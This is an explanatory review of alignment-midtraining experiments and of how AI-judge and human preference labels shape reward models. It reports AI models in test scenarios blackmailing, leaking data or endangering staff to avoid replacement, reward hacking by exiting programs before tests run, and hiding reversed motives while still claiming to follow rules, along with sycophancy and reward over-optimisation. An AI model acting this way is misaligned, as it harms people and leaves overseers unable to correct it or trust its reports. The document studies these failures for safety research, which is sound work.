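A set of examples can fit more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, each on a different set of documents about the model's preferences. In one set, the model prefers cream cheese to Brie because it values things that ordinary people can afford. In the other, it has the same preference because it favours American culture.

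Both copies then trained on the same chats about cheese, which mentioned neither reason. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents must have caused this difference, because the chats were identical.

They could have done so in two ways. They might have changed how the model interpreted the cheese chats, or they might simply have made it more pro-American before it saw any chats. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two possibilities by calculating

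T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how often the model shows the value. Suppose it takes pro-American positions 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the chats only and 60% with the documents only. If the two effects simply add up, the rate with both will be 65% and the formula gives zero. A rate of 80% would give 15 points, which would mean that the documents had changed what the model learned from the chats.

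Of the twelve results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed a combined effect of 16 points for America but none for affordability. The cheese result is therefore real in some models but not dependable. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on the kind of test in which Claude had blackmailed people. In this test, an agent handling company email discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. The researchers wrote a model spec explaining why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec,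 then on single-turn conversations that followed it.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5 32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. The documents alone also did far worse than the documents and conversations together. Baines and colleagues ran their own tests on the released models and measured 3% and 11% for the last row, close to the original figures.

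Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed between 10 and 60 times as many, depending on whether the conversations included reasoning. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both rates were then close to zero, so finding any remaining difference would require a harder test.

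Li and colleagues also found that explaining the reasons for rules helped. They compared three specs with the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that explained the values behind them, and one that added more detailed rules instead, matching the second in length. Both longer specs led to better behaviour. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes twisted them to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

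### Claude's constitution as reading material

Kutasov and colleagues believed that fiction about AIs was behind Claude's blackmail. If so, different fiction should help. They had a pretrained model write stories about AIs that follow the constitution, then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories before ordinary chat training. This clearly reduced misaligned actions, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests.

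A larger set combining stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% isn't comparable with the 1% from the advice conversations, because that experiment used a finished model and a wider set of tests. The blackmail rate was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens. The smaller sets differed slightly in content, so size may not explain the whole trend.

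Stories can narrate a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many in the larger set showed an AI setting boundaries, handling criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content was responsible, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

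In these experiments, models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 did too, so it may know Claude's values without fully identifying with the character.

The researchers applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to four versions of a small Claude model. The three that had trained on constitution documents kept their advantage over the fourth throughout.

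### OpenAI's larger replication

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a replication with a much more capable model. OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. It trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, one on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. It left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

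On the original two-option questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before. On most of the chat tests, which included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT use, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the version trained without them. On agentic tests, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

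In one chat test, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. This counts against the idea that the documents taught the model what kind of AI it was, since opposite documents should then have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour later. That could also explain why the model trained on extra misalignment documents in the original study ended up better than the ordinary one.

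### Motives that a few examples can reverse

Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business in which an AI clerk chooses a crew for each voyage. They first trained each model on documents that gave the clerk one of two motives, either following a charter that assigns work to the qualified crews that have had the least, or picking the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 example decisions. In the ambiguous version, the cheapest crew was always the right choice under the charter too, so the examples fitted both motives. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different crews.

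The results below are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of document training.

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% of examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Minimise cost | 92% | 46% |

Only 164 examples reversed a preference that the model had acquired from a large set of documents. The small number is a little misleading, because the other 8,028 examples gave the model no reason to prefer either motive. Always picking the cheapest crew would fit all 8,192 examples, while following the charter would get 164 of them wrong, so a model that learns from evidence should move towards choosing by cost. The result is still worrying for developers, because real training data contain mistakes, and a task that accidentally rewards cheating is this kind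 of conflicting example.

After training on the conflicting examples, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, so a developer who only asked the model about its motives would have missed the reversal.

Documents offered more protection when the remaining examples weren't ambiguous. Baines and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5 on the spec about self-preservation, with most conversations showing the intended behaviour. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on documents, compared with 65% in the model trained without them. When 20% contradicted it, the model trained on documents reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

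### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate the behaviour they want in every situation, and they hope that documents will cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this by describing seven charter rules in the documents but demonstrating only five in the later examples. The models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%.

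Even this improvement depended partly on demonstrations, because many of the documents showed clerks applying the two rules to particular cases. Replacing those documents with general descriptions of the same length reduced the gains in both models.

They found a similar problem with Python 4, a programming language they made up, in which every line ends in two semicolons. After reading about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four of its features correctly in 75% of tests. They then trained it on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that demonstrated four other features. Its use of the demonstrated features rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of the first four fell to 50%, so practising part of what the documents taught can apparently weaken the rest. The model often solved problems without the features it had only read about, for example by multiplying matrices with nested lists.

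### Google DeepMind's attempts

Google DeepMind used chat data to give Gemini 3 Flash positive traits fairly easily. Training on documents took many weeks of staff time to produce any good results, and it often badly damaged the model's general abilities.

One problem was that the team started with a model that had already learned to chat. Such a model can lose that skill and its ability to use tools when it trains on thousands of articles. Starting with a pretrained model, and teaching it to chat after it had trained on the documents, seemed to help.

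Another problem was that early versions of the model learned about their intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. When asked to list important principles for how AI systems should treat people, models trained on documents named far more of these traits than models trained only on chats.

The team credits its later success mainly to better documents. Before writing each one, they decided which trait it would show, what Gemini would do to show it, and how a reader would learn the reason. They also removed a recurring plot in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises it was right. The original specification was a short list of traits, which led to documents that forced traits into situations where they didn't belong. A fuller version explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them.

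The improved documents raised results on most of the four safety tests, often adding to the benefit from chat data. The team didn't test the changes one at a time, so it isn't clear which ones mattered.

### Why the results disagree

These studies used different documents, different later training and different tests:

| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Main test | Did the effect last? |
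|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs facing dilemmas | General chat and safety data | Two-option questions | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Principles and reasons | Conversations that follow the principles | Agentic scenarios | Yes |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | General chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Agentic scenarios | Yes |
| OpenAI | AIs facing dilemmas | Mathematics, code and reasoning | Questions, chats and agentic tasks | Only on two-option questions |
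| Baines and colleagues | A fictional charter | Example decisions | Choosing a crew | Only without conflicting examples |

The format of the tests accounts for much of the disagreement between OpenAI and the study it replicated. Both found an effect on two-option questions that resembled the documents. OpenAI also ran more realistic, agentic tests, which the original study did not, and there the effect faded. Format can't explain the positive results from Anthropic's researchers, though, because their tests were also agentic.

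OpenAI's decision to leave out safety training seems more important. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents did little until the model also trained on conversations that put the principles into practice. If documents mainly change what a model learns from later examples, they would have little effect on a model that then trains only on mathematics and code. This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic's constitution documents reduced blackmail when followed only by general chat data, although the small amount of harmlessness data it included may have been enough. OpenAI could test whether the omission mattered by adding ordinary safety conversations to all three of its versions.

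The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI used descriptions of AIs making particular choices, while the more successful studies also explained general principles. OpenAI lists documents about a model's spec as something to try next. But Anthropic's first stories worked even though they weren't essays about principles, and removing concrete cases from the charter documents made them less effective. The best documents probably combine cases with reasons, as Google DeepMind concluded from its own failures. No study has compared scenarios, principles and a mixture of the two with the same model and the same later training.

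Reinforcement learning weakens the effect in some settings. Baines and colleagues trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the ambiguous crew decisions, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. After SFT, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than one that hadn't. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Anthropic's experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the effect. What is rewarded probably matters more than the training method. A model gets no reward for keeping the values in its documents when it trains on mathematics problems or on crew choices that fit both motives.

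Model size is a weaker explanation. The charter results were fragile in models from 12 billion to 110 billion parameters, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report benefits in commercial models. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, compared three sizes of the same model family using a different kind of document. They invented a token and trained models on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly when it appears, but not otherwise. They then trained the models to give risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested them without it.

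In the 120-billion-parameter model, the documents reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% and other misaligned behaviour from 41% to 17%. The benefit didn't reliably appear at either 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, so the difference is more likely due to training settings than to size. Telling the model in the system prompt during training to give harmful advice worked at least as well, without any special documents.

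### New beliefs and old ones

Documents may be better at creating an association than at breaking one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, perhaps because they learned in pretraining to associate cheating with being a bad AI. Other researchers had reduced this effect by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable.

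Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B the same thing beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. After this training, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But once reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its average score on the misalignment tests ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The system-prompt version still prevented most of the harm.

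They then wrote documents linking reward hacking to the unrelated view that actions should be judged by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave consequence-based answers to moral questions much more often after it learned to reward hack. Learning to reward hack without the documents had no such effect. The documents could therefore shape what the model learned from later training, as long as they didn't compete with an association it already had.

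This fits several other results. The cheese documents gave a model reasons for a preference where it previously had none, and the invented token had no earlier meaning to overcome. Anthropic's stories fit less well. They were meant to weaken an association between AIs and villainy that the model had learned from fiction, and blackmail fell sharply.

The two experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. Anthropic's largest sets had more than 300 million tokens, while the reward-hacking documents had about 200 million. Anthropic also started from a base model, whereas Jose and Stastny used a model that had already been through chat training, which Google DeepMind had found to be a poor starting point. And Anthropic's later training didn't teach the model to cheat, so it didn't test the new association in the way that exposed the weakness in Llama's.

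## Training reward models on AI judgements, and how these compare with human labels

Preference pairs give a model comparisons between answers, which are easier to supply than the conversations and documents it learns from directly. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people and models can both tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Judge models can label pairs much more cheaply than people can, but their mistakes pass into the reward model trained on those pairs, and from there into the student.

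### From a pair to a score

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number for a prompt and answer. Let r(a) and r(b) be its scores for two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(a is better) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(a) − r(b).

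The training loss is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigns to the label's preferred answer being the better of the two. P depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a score of 2 can't be interpreted without the other answer's score.

Suppose answer A warns a patient that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and answer B calls the combination perfectly safe. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, so the gap between the scores, d, is 1.5. The last column shows how strongly one training step pushes on d.

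| Label | Probability the model gives it | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better (correct) | 82% | 0.20 | 0.18, widening it |
| B is better (wrong) | 18% | 1.70 | 0.82, narrowing it |

The push equals one minus the probability in the second column, so the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability change it most. Here the push from the wrong label is 4.5 times as large as the push from the correct one.

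Random mistakes do limited damage. If a random share q of the labels on such pairs is wrong, the gap settles at log((1 − q)/q). That is 2.2 when 10% are wrong and 1.4 when 20% are, so A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. But if a judge always treats ibuprofen as harmless, every label on these pairs is wrong, and collecting more labels from that judge only pushes B's score further above A's. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is the reverse.

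Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss, but replaces d with a multiple of the expression in the section on example conversations.

### Pairs from a judge

UltraFeedback, from 2023, was the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe its pairing rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, a script randomly picks four answers from a pool of models, and a judge model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected one. In their own version, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer's score is the average of the four ratings.

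Tülu 3 used a similar method on about 271,000 prompts, with larger models writing the answers and GPT-4o judging them. The judging alone cost about $10,000.

In the second half of Constitutional AI, a judge model reads a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and one or more principles from a written constitution, then picks the answer that better fits the principles. Early versions ended the judge's text with "The answer is:" and compared the probabilities of the tokens A and B. Developers now more often have the judge write out its reasoning first. The labels train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human labels. Anthropic's paper introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for this method, but it now covers any use of AI labels in place of human ones.

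Developers can create some preference pairs without a judge. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then ask for a poem about a goldfish without that condition. The developer labels the first poem as the better answer to the original request because it follows the instruction. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates synthetic data without generating text. It starts from 1,000 human-labelled pairs, adds small random changes to the internal representations of existing answers, and trains the reward model on the results.

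### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Olmo 3's practice of labelling answers by model size came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. A student model may therefore learn from a pair even when both answers are worse than its own.

They started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after SFT but before preference training. They kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced its answers with those of two small models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

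| Preference pairs | Score after DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 57.5, about the same as the student before this training, yet its answers worked as well as those GPT-4o had picked from much larger models. Generating Qwen's answers took about 6% of the computing. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set, its labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave a score of 62.9.

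They also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points towards the correct direction. If the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the correct one is 0.7 for the student, 0.5 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the worse one, their accuracies are about 75%, 67% and 60%. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so the movement has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the correct direction, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

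The movement also carries the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these errors are unlikely to align with the student's own, so a limited amount of training usually helps. The argument is weaker if all three models share the same mistakes, as models trained on similar text may.

The method doesn't work with every pair of models. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the two models grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. Both models' answers became less likely during training, and since both were much better than the student's own, the student may have been unlearning good behaviour.

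Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 worse, because the model had little left to gain from imitation. The same reasoning became useful again when they paired it with much worse attempts.

Preference data from a single pair of models can also be too narrow. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared several preference datasets for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. A standard mixture raised the model's average score by 3.2 points. Data in which answers from OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model were preferred over those from its 1-billion-parameter model raised it by 1.3 points, and pairs from two Qwen3 models raised it by less than 0.2.

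### Choosing which answers to compare

When labels are expensive, developers can try to choose the most informative comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to each prompt from 30 models and tested ways of picking two to compare. Their own methods use a small reward model that estimates a range of likely scores for each answer. DeltaUCB picks the two answers whose scores could be furthest apart. Given three answers with ranges of 2 to 4, 2.3 to 2.7 and 0 to 2, it pairs the first with the third. DRTS draws random scores from the estimates and picks a likely best and a likely worst answer. A judge labels each pair, and the reward model learns from the labels before the next batch.

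They trained the Tülu 3 8B model on each dataset with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, DPO model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
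| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

A model learns little from comparing two excellent answers, which supports Geng and colleagues' emphasis on the gap in quality between answers. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs improved the DPO model more than 60,000 random pairs did. These methods need fewer labels, but the pipeline still has to generate 30 answers to every prompt, and the experiments scored all of them in advance.

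The Qwen pairs gave the best DPO model and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the pairs' lack of variety. A reward model can probably tell a 32-billion-parameter model's answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's by spotting the small model's clumsy prose, which doesn't help it compare two competent answers. Melikidze and colleagues also found that the pairs' advantage disappeared with two alternatives to DPO, including SimPO. Geng and colleagues had reported success with SimPO, but their pairs came from smaller models with a smaller gap between them.

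### Rubrics and judges as rewards

Developers can also skip the reward model and have a judge score each attempt against a rubric during reinforcement learning. In one template that Lambert reproduces, a model reads a science question and an ideal answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria have weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2.

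For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the interaction, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist, 1 for plain language and −2 for frightening the reader. An alarming answer that names the interaction and suggests a pharmacist scores 6. A calm answer that names the interaction in plain language but doesn't suggest a pharmacist also scores 6. If the developer changed the penalty to −1, the alarming answer would score 7 and reinforcement learning would favour it, so small changes in the weights can affect what the student learns.

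According to Lambert, rubrics have improved models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Writing one for every prompt adds to the cost, so developers often start from a general rubric for each subject. Several groups have trained models specifically to judge, but few published recipes use them. Lambert considers them unnecessary unless the task depends on private information, because the leading general models already have extensive training in judging.

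A small trained reward model can still compete with much larger judges. In 2025 tests on the JudgeBench benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer to knowledge questions 77% of the time, compared with 68% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting. o3-mini did better on reasoning questions, scoring 90% to the reward model's 76%. The reward model came from a project studying what makes preference data good.

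### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many already labelled by models, and tried to separate reliable labels from bad ones. Their first stage repeats a loop eight times and produces about a million pairs:

1. A model describes each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to judge this case.
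2. People check a small set of pairs using these descriptions. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They can consult other models, but the final decision has to be theirs. These are the gold labels.
3. A reward model trains on silver labels, which come from models, and the researchers test it on the gold ones.
4. A script looks for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If p is the probability it gave to the gold label, the script retrieves 8 similar pairs when p is 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. At 82%, as in the ibuprofen example, it retrieves two.
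5. Several models label the retrieved pairs, after reading similar pairs with gold labels. They vote, with the order of the answers shuffled, and their labels join the silver set.

Human labels therefore guide and test the process, while the reward model in the loop trains on labels from models.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. If the best reward model from the first stage gives the existing label a probability above 0.5, the pair does not need relabelling. Otherwise, the judges are shown gold examples and label it again. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. As a further filter, they kept original labels that agreed with this model and with either the judges or the best first-stage model. In all, 26 million pairs remained.

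The best of the eight resulting models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8. Adding pairs from the 14 million rejects to the training data with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the rejected pairs must have had the wrong answer marked as better. The starting model also mattered a lot, since Qwen3 8B trained on the same data averaged only 79.3.

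The researchers tested the effects of scale and curation separately on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. Training on 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the set, was enough to beat the previous best open model.

They then looked at who should do the curating, using only the first round of the first stage. Filtering with judge models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples improved on unguided judges by 0.9 points. A second experiment varied the help that people received:

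| Labelling by people | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Seeing only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also seeing the model-written descriptions | 72.1 |
| Also using search engines and other models | 74.2 |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided people is therefore no more convincing than the gain from unaided judges. The labels that worked came from people who had a search engine, a model's notes and time to check. These labels are hard to classify as either human or AI, and a study that only compares the two may miss what makes a label good.

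### Why older benchmark scores are weak evidence

These comparisons depend on the tests. The original RewardBench, from 2024, gives a reward model two answers and counts how often it scores the better one higher. Scores soon rose above 90%, but Liu and colleagues tested 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% didn't reliably do better on seven newer tests than those scoring about 80%. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a starting model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores even went with worse results when the reward models were used to train a student model.

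One likely reason is that many of RewardBench's prompts came from existing tests of chat models. Developers were already optimizing for those tests, so a reward model could do well on familiar material. A model that guesses between two answers also scores 50%, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both features. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, and most tests have one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter u, and ties. In a tie, several answers are equally right, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Leading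 models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts well how good it is at picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks, and the correlation between the models' scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87.

The scores are much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. When 17 of the reward models trained the Tülu 3 8B model, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced students of about the same quality. Some of the highest scorers barely helped, because they were built on a different version of Llama from the student or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the top model's training recipe and applying it to a model from the same line as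 the student, rather than simply using the top model.

Who labels the benchmark also matters. *Cheems* (2025) reports that its Chinese benchmark better predicted the results of picking the best of 32 answers when humans labelled it than when GPT-4o did. A benchmark labelled by a model may give higher scores to other models that share the labelling model's mistakes.

### Length, order, familiarity and flattery

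Judges and reward models can favour an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its content. RM-Bench measures this for style by pairing right and wrong answers written with different amounts of detail and formatting. In the easy pairs, the right answer is the more elaborate one. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is. These are the figures that Liu and colleagues report for the share of pairs in which each reward model chose correctly:

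| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B (2024) | 89% | 72% | 42% |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 80% | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 0.6B | 90% | 78% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 97% | 95% | 87% |

The first model did worse than chance when the wrong answer looked more impressive. Reinforcement learning with that reward would often favour longer, more heavily formatted answers over correct ones. Better data reduced this bias but did not remove it, and the smallest new model was almost as biased as the old 70-billion-parameter one.

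Some judges also favour whichever answer comes first. The usual remedy is to shuffle the order and ask several times. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 32B judged each pair 32 times in random order. On average, the winner received 92% of the votes for pairs of chat answers and 88% for pairs of summaries. A judge that always chose the first answer would average about 57%, so order can't have decided most of these pairs. But agreement among the votes shows only that the judge is consistent, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

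AI judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, as Lambert notes in discussing earlier research. Having the same judge vote repeatedly doesn't correct this bias, because the preference is the same on every vote. Using judges from several developers, as Liu and colleagues did, should help if the judges' preferences differ, but it won't help much if they were all trained on similar data.

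Human labels can also favour flattery, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Lambert attributes to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman the suggestion that someone other than the prompt's author should label the answers. This makes long conversations harder to collect, since the person chatting has to wait for someone else to choose an answer. Removing flattering answers from the data may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a habit of agreeing with users can pass to a student model through preference pairs on neutral subjects, much as a fondness for cats passed through number lists.

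### What happens when a model optimises for the score

A small bias in a reward can have a large effect, because training favours answers with high scores, including those that score highly because of the bias. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its expected score is about 2.5 above average, of which about 1.25 comes from true quality and the rest from error. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, the expected score is about 3.9 above average, but only about 0.8 of that comes from quality.

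In this example, quality still improves. Quality can get worse when the error comes from something a model can produce without limit, such as length. Geng and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using a harmless feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average. After they trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in the training pairs had three headings, the average hardly changed.

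The pairs trained the model to favour more headings but set no upper limit. A judge that slightly but consistently prefers longer answers produces the same kind of pairs. Delta learning carries the same risk for any habit that larger models show more often than smaller ones.

Developers limit the damage from errors in the reward by penalising the student for moving away from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, they maximise the reward minus λ times the KL divergence between the student and the model it started from. A larger λ protects more against these errors but also limits what the student can learn from the reward. The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, so developers still need to check the results against something other than the reward, such as fresh human labels.

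### Comparing human and AI labels

The first trials of RLAIF, in 2022 and 2023, gave encouraging results. They mostly covered chat and summarisation, where fluency and politeness matter a lot, and they compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, ignoring the difference in price. Some researchers concluded from this limited evidence that AI labels could replace human ones entirely.

Later studies covered a broader range of tasks, including reasoning. Lambert summarises their finding as a division of labour in which people label a selected set of difficult pairs and a judge labels the rest. This makes sense if a judge's mistakes cluster in particular kinds of questions, because human labels are most useful where the judge would be wrong. Those questions are hard to find, since a judge can be wrong with high confidence. One solution is Liu and colleagues' loop of checking a sample by hand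 and then searching for pairs that resemble the failures.

Banerjee and colleagues asked which kind of data produces the better model for a fixed amount of money. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. To make the synthetic data, a Tülu 3 8B model played a user with a random persona for the conversation task, or wrote a post for the summarising task, and then wrote two answers. The Qwen3 32B judge picked the better answer by its 32 votes.

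The human-labelled data came from four existing datasets. The researchers estimated from wages in an earlier Anthropic project that each human-labelled pair cost $1.30, while a synthetic pair cost 1.0 cents for conversation and 1.9 cents for summaries. So $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs, about 98,000 synthetic conversation pairs, or 51,500 synthetic summary pairs. For each budget, they trained the model with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. gpt-oss-20b judged how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts.

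Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or declined. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on conversation fell from 88% to 79%, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. More pairs probably added little new information, because one small model wrote all the answers and one judge labelled them.

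Human data improved more slowly but kept improving. For conversation, $13,000 of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators followed detailed guidelines, took Llama and Qwen past the best synthetic result, though not Olmo. For summaries, human data never caught up. Small amounts even made Qwen worse:

| Human-labelled summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
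| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

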